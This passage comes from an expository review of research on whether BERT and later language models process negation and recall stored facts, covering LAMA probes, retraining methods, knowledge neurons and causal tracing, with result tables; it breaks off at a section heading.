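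A model could satisfy this objective by giving "soul" a low probability everywhere. To prevent that, Hosseini and colleagues also used pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first exactly. For these pairs and for ordinary Wikipedia sentences, they penalized the model if its probabilities moved away from those of the original BERT.

On T-REx, the negated error rate fell from 21.42% to 11.86%, while precision on the plain questions stayed at about 29%. A control model that got only the training meant to preserve its probabilities had an error rate of 21.77%, so the improvement on T-REx came from the unlikelihood objective. On SQuAD, the error rate fell from 8.61% to 2.10%, but the control training alone lowered it to 4.97%, so only part of that improvement came from the unlikelihood objective.

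The retrained model still predicted "Apple" for "iOS is developed by [MASK]", but adding "not" changed its top answer from "Apple" to "Microsoft". For "Charles Nodier did not die in [MASK]", it predicted "vain", "error" and "doubt" instead of "Paris". During the unlikelihood training, the sentence before the blank always stated the fact. The negated LAMA questions have no such sentence, so the model applied what it had learned to facts or associations stored in its parameters.

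However, the method was fragile. Without the first sentence, the error rate on T-REx stayed at 21.54%. With BERT-large, the same settings slightly raised the error rate, from 22.97% to 23.49%. Faster training lowered it to 20.86% but also reduced precision on plain questions from 30.76% to 28.41%.

### Judging which sentence comes next

Rezaei and Blanco suspected that BERT ignores "not" because it was never trained on how adding or removing a negation affects whether a text makes sense. They devised two further training tasks that both use pairs of neighboring sentences from Wikipedia.

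In the first task, the model sees only one sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, the answer for "The weather report showed sunny skies" is yes, because the next sentence is "But it didn't stay that way".

The second task is a variation on next sentence prediction. Rezaei and Blanco created the wrong continuations by reversing the polarity of the real next sentence instead of using random sentences. They added a negation if the sentence had none and removed it if it had one. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the model should accept "It didn't display any images" and reject "It displayed some images". The wrong continuation in this example has no negation, but in others it does, so the model can't identify the right one just by checking for a negation.

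The next table shows the results on T-REx. "Polarity prediction" is the first task and "reversal detection" the second.

| Model | Plain precision, original | Plain precision, reversal detection | Negated error, original | Negated error, polarity prediction | Negated error, reversal detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.48% | 28.78% | 22.31% | 6.93% | 2.35% |
| BERT-large | 30.02% | 29.00% | 24.88% | 9.23% | 5.71% |
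| RoBERTa-base | 11.93% | 11.28% | 11.36% | 1.81% | 0.31% |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.48% | 15.46% | 14.32% | 3.08% | 0.38% |

Neither task involves filling in a blank. Rezaei and Blanco also penalized changes to the parameters that matter most for predicting masked words, which helps explain why BERT-base still answered almost as many plain questions correctly. But it nearly stopped repeating those answers after "not", so the original error rate of 22.31% mostly reflects how the model handled negation and is weak evidence of which facts it had stored. The result doesn't show whether the model was recalling facts or associating words, because further training could suppress either one after "not".

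Training on polarity prediction cut BERT-base's error rate by more than two thirds. Any improvement is surprising, because the task teaches a model when writers tend to use negation but nothing directly about what a negation rules out.

### Lower error rates and better understanding

Rezaei and Blanco warn that random answers to negated questions would also bring the error rate close to zero. When they trained RoBERTa-large on both tasks at once, its negated error rate on T-REx was only 0.78%, but this means little because its precision on plain questions had dropped from 15.48% to 3.68%, leaving it few correct answers to repeat when the questions were negated.

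Singh, Kumar and Sridhar (2023), in *NLMs*, reached similarly low error rates by training models on Wikipedia sentences followed by negated continuations. The rate on T-REx was 2.39% for BERT-base and 0.01% for RoBERTa-large. But the retrained BERT-base predicted "disputed", "Olympics" and "merged" for "The capital of South Korea is not [MASK]". Its second choice for where Charles Nodier did not die was "France", which makes the sentence false because he died in Paris.

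Singh and colleagues used only 5,000 training examples. BERT-base's error rate was 2.39% with 5,000 examples but 14.95% with 20,000, which is hard to explain if the original problem was simply a shortage of negated sentences.

A better check uses tasks that a model can't solve just by avoiding one word. In natural language inference, a model reads a text and decides whether a statement follows from it. For example, "Tropical Storm Debby is blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" implies that a tropical storm has caused loss of life. Hossain and colleagues took 500 such pairs from each of three collections, added "not" to the text, the statement or both, and worked out the correct answers again.

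On the pairs from RTE, the smallest collection, reversal detection raised BERT-large's accuracy from 53.4% to 78.9%. Singh and colleagues list a baseline that always answers "does not follow", and it also scores 78.9%. The two scores are identical for each way of adding "not" as well, at 80.2%, 91.0% and 65.6%, so BERT-large had almost certainly learned to give the same answer to every negated pair. RoBERTa-large did better than this baseline, but the extra training raised its accuracy only from 84.7% to 87.2%.

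It is harder to do well on CondaQA by always giving the same answer. The dataset contains 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages with negation, and each passage also has three edited versions. For a sentence like "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park," one edit rewords it, another changes what the negation applies to ("He went to the store, but he didn't go to the park"), and the third removes the negation ("He went to the store and the park"). Group consistency is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage.

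The table compares the original models with those trained on reversal detection, after fine-tuning on CondaQA. The figures in parentheses, added here, are the accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is roughly the consistency we would expect if a model's errors on the four versions were independent.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained | Group consistency, original | Group consistency, retrained |
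|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 47.8% | 3.4% (4.2%) | 3.6% (5.2%) |
| BERT-large | 48.5% | 51.9% | 3.6% (5.5%) | 11.1% (7.3%) |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 57.3% | 2.4% (5.4%) | 17.6% (10.8%) |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 68.0% | 29.6% (17.7%) | 34.0% (21.4%) |

BERT-base's negated error rate on T-REx fell by almost 90%, but its group consistency barely changed, so the lower error rate is not a sign of better understanding. The evidence is more favorable for BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. Their group consistency started below the level expected from independent errors, which would happen if they often gave the same answer regardless of the passage, and ended above it.

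A further experiment suggests that RoBERTa-base improved because it had to compare the two sentences. Rezaei and Blanco trained it on versions of reversal detection that only added negations or only removed them, which it could probably solve by checking for "not". Its consistency rose to only 4.7% and 4.8%, compared with 17.6% when the task included both kinds of change. For RoBERTa-large, however, the simpler versions worked almost as well as the full one.

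Some of these gains are small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, report that the original RoBERTa-large scored 54.1% on CondaQA when fine-tuning stopped after ten passes through the data and 64.9% after eighteen. That difference is more than three times the gain from reversal detection. In the same paper, adding a rewording that avoids the negation, such as "free" for "unpaid", raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy to 67.1% without any extra training on negation beforehand, though only 64% of a sample of these rewordings kept the original meaning.

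## Recall or guessing: tests of where the answers come from

Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT answers LAMA questions more by shallow pattern matching than by recalling facts. In their view, it mostly predicts words that often occur with the subject, such as "religious" with "Quran", and ignores "not". But their experiments recorded only which words BERT predicted, and different processes can produce the same predictions.

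### Three readings of the same answers

On the *association reading*, BERT has stored no fact about Havana and has only learned that "Havana" and "Cuba" tend to appear together, or that a certain kind of name or sentence goes with a certain answer. On the *negation reading*, BERT has stored the fact that Havana is the capital of Cuba and retrieves it, but "not" doesn't change the result. On the *competition reading*, BERT has stored the fact but gives another word in the input, such as a misprime, a higher probability than the right answer.

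The negation and competition readings can both be true, since one is about negated questions and the other about misprimed ones. A model could also store some facts and rely on association for the rest, so the important question is how many of its right answers each reading explains.

| Change to the question | Association reading | Negation reading | Competition reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | same answer | same answer | no prediction |
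| Add a misprime | answer often changes | no prediction | answer often changes |
| Remove clues in names | accuracy drops | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |
| Ask something else about the same subject | often the same answer | different answer | different answer |

The 2020 tests can't establish which reading is correct because, as the first two rows show, the association reading predicts the same result as one of its rivals in each test. The predictions differ in the last two rows, which require a different kind of experiment.

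### Guessing from names

In a paper first titled *BERT Is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, Poerner and colleagues measured how much of BERT's score depends on names. BERT-base predicted the wrong native language for four French-speaking actors: Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

Two filters on the Google-RE and T-REx questions measure how often an answer can be guessed from a name. The first removes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second tests each part of a person's name by giving BERT sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", and removes the original question if the right answer is among BERT's top three. It removed more than half of the questions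 about native languages.

| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT-base, names replaced | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The last row is a control in which the researchers replaced each name with a vector, a list of numbers that a separate program had learned for that person or thing from Wikipedia's text and links. BERT's input then contained information about Jean Marais but not the name "Jean". Its score barely changed when the filters removed the guessable questions, so those questions were probably easier because BERT was given the names, not because they were easier in general.

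Names explain a good part of BERT's score, but BERT-large kept about three quarters of its score after both filters. That fraction doesn't measure how many facts it has stored, because the filters err in both directions. They removed the question about Jean Marais's language, although BERT may have stored the fact that he spoke French, and they kept others whose answers a model could guess from the template.

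The first filter also removes the question of what Platonism is named after, so BERT-large's switch from "Plato" to "Cicero" after a misprime is weak evidence about stored facts.

### Guessing from the template

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much the template alone determines BERT-large's answers. They built a second set of questions, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by favoring common answers.

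| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of questions covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Precision at 1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |
| Best score from always giving the same answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |

BERT-large kept giving the same few answers even though they were now rarely correct, and its precision fell by almost half. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", to see what the model predicts from the template alone. For more than half of the relations, the resulting answer distribution correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for complete WIKI-UNI questions. They called this "guided guessing", in which the template supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

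The same table is evidence against the stronger claim that the model ignores the subject. BERT-large beat the best constant answer by about 8 percentage points on LAMA and about 15 on WIKI-UNI. A model that ignored the subject could not score 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, so the subject must matter for many answers. Some of the lead may come from clues in the subjects' names, because WIKI-UNI otherwise follows LAMA's criteria and probably contains questions like the one about the Fiat. On the other hand, distributing the answers more evenly also brings in rarer ones, which would be harder to recall even for a model that never guessed.

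Template bias also makes it risky to improve a model's score by rewording the template. For the relation between people and where they worked, BERT-large scored 11.0% with "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40.3% with "[X] was born in [Y]", even though the second template is about birthplace. Cao and colleagues found that templates did better on LAMA when the answers they produced without a subject were distributed more like LAMA's correct answers.

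A low score can also come from an answer of the wrong type. The ungrammatical prompt "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored 0% for citizenship. When the researchers put ten examples with other subjects before each question, average precision over all relations rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, and precision for citizenship rose by 43 percentage points. The examples mostly helped BERT-large give the right type of answer, such as a country. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer rose in the ranking in 33% of cases and fell in 31%, so the examples barely helped the model choose among them.

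Guesses based on names and guesses based on templates both support the view that models answer by association, but they don't explain an answer like "Cuba" for Havana. The name "Havana" gives no hint of Cuba, and "is the capital of" fits any country, so the association would have to come from how often the two words appear together.

### How often two words appear together

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner, Schütze and colleagues estimated how strongly such counts affect a model's answers. A simple correlation would not be enough, since Havana and Cuba appear together partly because Havana is Cuba's capital. Changing the counts in the training text and retraining BERT would test the effect directly but would be very expensive, so they used statistical methods that estimate causal effects from existing data.

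They counted how often each subject and each possible answer appear in the same sentence in Wikipedia and BERT's book corpus. They then compared each subject's most frequent companion with its next most frequent one. Let $h$ be 1 if a word is the subject's most frequent companion and 0 if it isn't, and let $c$ be the number of sentences the two share, sorted into five size groups. The probability that the model predicts the word, if one could set $h$ by hand, is

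$$P(\text{predicted} \mid do(h)) = \sum_{c} P(\text{predicted} \mid h, c)\,P(c)$$

The effect is the difference between this probability for $h=1$ and for $h=0$. Summing over the groups keeps the raw count from distorting the comparison. The researchers used a similar method to estimate the effects of the answer appearing most often with the template and of the exact completed sentence appearing in the training text.

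| Model | Subject and answer together | Template and answer together | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| 25 further BERT-base models, average | 17.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's data | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The figures are in percentage points. A model that always predicted the word that most often appears with the subject would score 100 in the first column, and models with random parameters scored close to 0. BERT therefore relies on co-occurrence to a limited extent. The effect varies widely between relations. In the 25 further models, it was 58 points for both capitals and manufacturers, 51 for continents and 2 for places of birth.

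These results count against simple association as an explanation for BERT's birthplace errors, which more likely come from names and templates. For capitals, the results seem to support that explanation. But the design can't cleanly separate association from a failure to process "not".

To test whether a model ignores the relation in a question, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 "anti-patterns", sentences that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. The model completed "Safari is a product of [MASK]" with "Apple" and "Safari was sold to [MASK]" with "Boeing", so the relation did affect its answer. Other anti-patterns are negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of [MASK]", for which the prediction was still "France". Their calculation treats this as evidence that the model relies on co-occurrence, but a model that had stored the fact about Paris and ignored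 "not" would give the same answer.

As a check, Elazar and colleagues simulated a model that always gives the correct answer, and it scored only 0.2. Simulating a second model that recalls every fact but ignores "not" would show how much of the effect for capitals comes from negation alone. The estimate also depends on the assumption, which they describe as untestable, that they measured everything that affects both the counts and the predictions.

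### Which words a prediction depends on

In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia sentences instead of LAMA questions. One example gives Columbus's birth and death dates and describes him as an Italian explorer. They masked the date of his death, had the model predict it, and then masked more words to see how much worse the prediction got.

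They chose the additional words to mask in four ways: the words that determine the answer according to a database (here "Columbus" and "died"), the words closest to the blank, the words that most often occur with the answer, and random words. The score for a prediction was 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. For the version of BERT-large that distinguishes capital letters, masking the closest words lowered the average score by 0.41. Masking the words that most often occur with the answer lowered it by 0.18, masking the words that determine the answer by 0.16, and masking random words by 0.10.

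Li and colleagues concluded that these models learn facts inefficiently, because they depend more on nearby and co-occurring words than on the ones that matter. The comparison with nearby words is unfair because, without them, a model can't tell whether a date, a verb or a place belongs in the blank, so even a model with perfect knowledge would do badly. Removing the words that matter, on the other hand, might barely affect a model that had stored the fact, because the full sentence contains many other clues. If "Columbus" is missing, "Italian explorer" and the date of birth still identify him.

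Their second result is more informative. For each fact, they measured how much the model's prediction depended on each group of words, then compared this with how accurately and consistently the model answered separate template questions about the same fact. Models did better on facts for which they relied on the determining words. Relying on co-occurring words made little difference, and relying on nearby words was associated with worse answers. This is what we would expect if BERT had stored some facts as relations between subject and answer and learned others only as patterns of wording.

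### Neurons that affect single facts

The studies so far use a model's answers to infer what it has stored. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the facts inside BERT-base. Each of its 12 layers contains a feed-forward network with 3,072 internal units, or neurons. Dai and colleagues treated these networks as a kind of memory, in which certain inputs activate a neuron, which then makes certain output words more probable.

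To find the neurons responsible for a fact, they calculated how much each one contributes to the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal level. A neuron could score highly because it responds to one wording, so the researchers kept only neurons that scored highly across many templates for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000.

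Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

The neurons also seemed to respond to what a sentence expresses. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, their average activation was 5.8 for a sentence saying that Dublin is Ireland's "capital and largest city". It was only 1.3 for one calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences contain "Dublin" and "Ireland", so an association between the two names can't explain the difference. (The sentences are the extremes from a large collection, so they don't show how reliable the pattern is.)

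Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's vector from what the selected neurons add to the output, and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never worked. But this is a fairly weak control, since most random neurons would hardly be active for the question, and editing an inactive neuron has little effect.

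Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in BERT itself against the association reading. A good further test would be to measure whether the neurons for "Havana is the capital of Cuba" are just as active when the question contains "not". If they were, that would strongly support the negation reading.

### Do the neurons store knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for neurons associated with a rule of grammar instead of a fact. English requires "this" and "that" before singular nouns and "these" and "those" before plural ones. The researchers found one neuron in BERT associated with the singular words and another with the plural ones. These neurons were in the same layers as the ones for facts and about as easy to locate.

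Switching off the plural neuron made "these", "those" and other plural words like "several" less probable. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede singular nouns ("scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together rather than the grammatical rule. They suggest that feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns", which can look like grammatical or factual knowledge but are neither.

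The edits were also weak. In grammar tests, they reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% for Dai's method in other models.

A stronger editing method, ROME, changes the parameters of one layer and almost always produces the intended answer. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model, name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

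The results show that finding a neuron that affects an answer isn't enough to show that the network has stored a fact there. They are weaker evidence that no fact is stored. Switching off two neurons out of tens of thousands may fail simply because the rest of the network holds the same information. Requiring an edit to also work in reverse tests for knowledge in a strong sense. Factual recall, as opposed to word association, only requires a stored link from the subject and the relation to the answer. A link from Canada to Ottawa but not back would be enough for a model to answer the LAMA question.

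### Separating recall from guesses

If both recall and guessing produce right answers, studies of how models recall facts may be averaging over the two. Saynova and colleagues checked a popular set of 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier studies had used as examples of recall. They found that the model probably answers 510 of them using shortcuts such as names, and that 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the facts.

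They built new sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2. An answer counts as *exact recall* only if it meets four conditions:

- It is correct.
- It is among the model's top three answers for at least five different wordings of the question.
- No clue in the name or the template points to it.
- The subject's Wikipedia page gets enough views that the model has probably memorized the fact.

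The *heuristics* category contains answers that the model gives consistently about invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything. *Guesswork* means answers of the right type that change with the wording.

They then applied causal tracing to each group. This method adds noise to the subject, which usually ruins the prediction, then restores the model's original internal values at one position and layer at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. For exact recall, the recovered probability peaked clearly when they restored the feed-forward networks in the middle layers at the last word of the subject. None of the other groups had this peak. When the researchers mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the average showed the peak even though two thirds of the examples didn't have it individually.

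Similarly, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the end of the sentence lowered the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and about 40% for guesswork. A small classifier given only the causal tracing results could distinguish the three groups and a fourth group of ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

This is good evidence that recall and guessing are different processes within the same model, and that accuracy alone can't distinguish them. It doesn't show how often each occurs, because the researchers picked clear examples and left out the rest. They also warn that their filters miss some clues. They didn't test masked models, so the peak may look different in BERT or be absent.

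*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) also uses invented names, but pairs them with real ones. It examines whether models that label texts about public figures draw on memory when the text lacks the answer. It measures how much more often a model gives the remembered answer for a real name than for the invented names matched with it. Subtracting the result for invented names removes the effect of what a model could infer from a name alone. This matters even for models with excellent recall. The three models tested got the gender of public figures right more than 99.9% of the time, but a first name often indicates gender.

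*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching between English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names typically changed the accuracy of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models by no more than about one percentage point. In that test, the surrounding text led to the fact and the name was incidental, so the result doesn't show that these models would avoid BERT's mistake with Daniel Ceccaldi.

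### Can "not" reveal what is stored?

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used negation as a direct test of storage. They trained LLaMA 3 and Gemma on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. They then calculated a negation ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

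If a model has learned only that these words go together, "not" should make no difference and the ratio should be close to 1. If it has learned the fact, the ratio should be well above 1.

One group of models trained on plain statements of each fact in ten wordings, and the other on texts that conveyed the facts indirectly. For example, an indirect text about France would say that London is colored red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is colored green. "Paris" then appears with "France" no more often than "London" does.

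After training on plain statements, the models gave the right city a much higher probability than other cities, but their negation ratio was close to 1. After training on the indirect texts, the ratio was clearly higher. The two kinds of training also led to different results in tasks without "not". Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B answered all simple questions correctly, but on questions that required combining two facts, the version trained on plain statements scored 38.8% and the version trained on indirect texts scored 92.5%.

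LAMA questions closely resemble the plain statements, so these results make the association reading more plausible. A model can answer every direct question about a fact and still have learned too little to make a simple inference from it. But what Zhang and colleagues call co-occurrence includes the relation, since the model learns to connect "Copperton" with both "capital" and "Andoria". Others would call that a stored fact that the model can't use flexibly. The association and negation readings differ here mainly in what counts as a fact.

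The negation ratio works as a test only for models that can otherwise process "not". BERT-base mostly can't, since it repeated forbidden verbs even when the relevant information was in the input. The ratios are also erratic. For Charles Nodier's place of death, BERT-base gives "Paris" a probability of 26% without "not" and 9% with it, a ratio of almost 3. For "fly" after "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", BERT-large's ratio is about 0.8. BERT-large is unlikely to lack the fact that birds fly if BERT-base has stored where an obscure French writer died, so in these models a ratio near 1 is better evidence of trouble with negation than of a missing fact.

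### Right answers that rank below the top

The competition reading predicts that a misprime lowers the right answer's rank without removing it. Of the eight misprimed examples that Kassner and Schütze printed, BERT-large answered two correctly and ranked the right answer second or third in five of the other six. For instance, after "Microsoft?", the model's top answer for the owner of Lexus was "Microsoft" at about 30%, with "Toyota" third at 7%.

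This fits the competition reading, though eight chosen examples can't establish it. A highly ranked answer can also have a very low probability. After "Kiev?", "Moscow" ranked second with a probability of 0.2%. And an association between "Lexus" and "Toyota" could survive a misprime as well as a stored fact could. The same problem affects the finding that BERT-large is much harder to mislead when the misleading passage is in a separate segment. The model's original answer must still have been available, but that answer could have been a guess.

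Studies of larger models support the idea that a wrong top answer doesn't prove a fact is missing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers with such low probability that the model almost never produces them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, made these answers easier to recall without adding new facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall, not storage, is now the bottleneck for factual accuracy.

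*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) applies this idea to misleading input. A model that repeats a false statement from its input may have memorized an answer but followed the input instead, or it may have memorized no answer. To tell these cases apart, the study first tested each model on 2,146 questions without any false statement. On some topics, such as who wrote a book, small models almost never produced the right answer. When the task was only to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one, accuracy was at least 50% for every model and topic.

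The study concludes that even small models favor the right answer. But random guessing would score 50%, so the lowest scores are not evidence of stored facts. Scores well above 50% are better evidence, as long as the wrong option would seem equally plausible to someone who knows only the name.

Kassner and Schütze began with a similar step, mispriming only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Each misprime therefore had a correct answer to displace, but BERT may have guessed that answer instead of recalling a stored fact. A stricter test would use only questions that pass Poerner and colleagues' filters and whose answers BERT doesn't rank highly when the subject is masked. If misprimes displaced these answers about as often as guessable ones, being misled by a misprime would be weak evidence that BERT lacks the fact.

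## Negation in later, larger models

Most language models released since 2020 work from left to right, so they can't use anything that comes after a blank. Many also have extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Researchers therefore rarely test them on masked words and instead use unfinished sentences ("An expectorant isn't a type of") or questions ("What is not the capital of Spain?"), which a model can answer in several words. If a newer model does better than BERT on these tests, the reason could be its size, its design, its extra training or the test format.

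Running negated LAMA on newer models would remove some of this uncertainty. The latest run seems to be Rezaei and Blanco's, published in February 2025, which covers only BERT and RoBERTa. There seems to be no published run on ModernBERT, a newer model of BERT's type, or on masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Diffusion models would be a natural choice because they learn to predict masked words and some have billions of parameters. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested three of them on questions with single-token answers, like those in LAMA, but it studied how the models use context, not negation.

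### GPT-3 and its contemporaries

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave left-to-right models the 3,360 negated ConceptNet questions that Jang and colleagues had written for masked models. They also used 27,546 sentences to be completed with a synonym or an antonym of a given word, such as "Greed is an antonym of". The models ranged from a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and included InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

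Each negated question comes with a list of wrong completions. For "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", these are "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The weighted hit rate measures how much of the probability of a model's top $k$ words goes to words on this list:

$$\text{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \, h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability of the model's $i$-th word, and $h_i$ is 1 if that word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. A lower hit rate is better. If the top five words have a combined probability of 60%, and the only two on the list are "drug" at 20% and "medicine" at 10%, the hit rate is 0.5.

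The smallest GPT-Neo model did best, at about the level of BERT-base. Hit rates, where lower is better, rose with model size and were 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters, 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation. They also cite other tests in which performance on negated questions stayed flat or fell as models grew, though very large instruction-trained models partly reversed this trend.

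The conclusion about model size has the same weakness as Jang and colleagues' earlier one, because the hit rate doesn't correct for larger models' better recall. Truong and colleagues link the trend to larger models' tendency to memorize more of their training text.

They also put the true statement in front of the negated one, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". The hit rate rose sharply, and it rose further when they replaced "expectorant" with "[MASK]" in both sentences, although the models then had no subject to recall facts about. In this version, the models were evidently repeating a word from the input, so the errors are not evidence about stored facts.

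### What instruction training changed

Instruction training slightly worsened the hit rate on the ConceptNet questions but improved scores on most tasks where the model had to choose a label. When asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, GPT-3 was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. InstructGPT scored 68.7%, and 78.0% when the prompt also explained the two terms.

The results on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, are weak evidence that InstructGPT reasons about "not". It scored 76.7% on the negated pairs, or 80.7% with a reminder that the task involved negation. Singh and colleagues reported that always answering "does not follow" scores 78.9% on these pairs. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 21.1%, exactly the score for always answering "follows", so it probably gave that answer every time.

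Training on questions can also help masked models. Asher and Bhar trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions and answers, and repeated their test on 51 negated LAMA questions. BERT-large gave the same answer to the plain and negated versions 17 times, down from 30 before the training, and RoBERTa-large did so 10 times, down from 32. On their larger set of 2,926 questions, the improvement was proportionally smaller, with BERT-large repeating its answer 814 times, down from 970.

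Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well on a small sample of their hardest items. Rezaei and Blanco's attempt to produce training data with Llama 2 and GPT-4 also suggests that newer models are sensitive to how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. They told the models to add or remove a negation in Wikipedia sentences and change nothing else, but the models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that this happened because training for truthfulness had discouraged the models from writing false statements.

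### Moving toward the right answer

A model can respond to "not" and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured whether models responded to negation separately from whether they answered correctly. They tested six open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, all without instruction training, to study what models learn from predicting text.

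They wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 add another 81, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt in a pair has its own answer, here "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one. A model is correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other answer, even if it ranks a third word above both.

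Sensitivity compares the two prompts. Let $y_+$ be the answer to the positive prompt $P_+$ and $y_-$ the answer to the negated prompt $P_-$. A pair counts as sensitive if

$$\log\frac{p(y_- \mid P_-)}{p(y_+ \mid P_-)} > \log\frac{p(y_- \mid P_+)}{p(y_+ \mid P_+)}$$

Suppose "frog" is 100 times as probable as "dog" after "indeed", and only twice as probable after "not". The model has moved in the right direction, so the pair counts as sensitive, but it still prefers "frog", so its answer to the negated prompt is wrong. (Shivagunde and colleagues used "sensitivity" for something else, the share of pairs in which the top answer changes.)

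| Model | Positive prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

All six models answered about half of the negated prompts correctly, but nearly all their preferences shifted in the right direction. BERT's preferences could also have shifted this way in Ettinger's test, even though it scored 0% on sentences like "A robin is not a tree".

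The sensitivity measure is easy to satisfy, because a shift in the odds from 100:1 to 99:1 counts as much as a complete reversal. The positive prompts also contain "indeed", which may itself make "frog" more probable, in which case replacing it with almost any other word could lower the preference for "frog". Zhou and colleagues checked that randomly chosen answer words did not produce the same average shift, but a control with a neutral word in place of "not" would show how much of the effect comes from negation. Kletz and colleagues ran such a control on the masked models, using "very".

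Using a single right answer also makes the accuracy figures a little too low. "Dog" is one of hundreds of animals that aren't amphibians, so a model may give "frog" more probability than "dog" and still favor the other right answers as a group. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, to between 52.8% and 64.2%, but remained far below accuracy on positive prompts.

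### Switching off late attention

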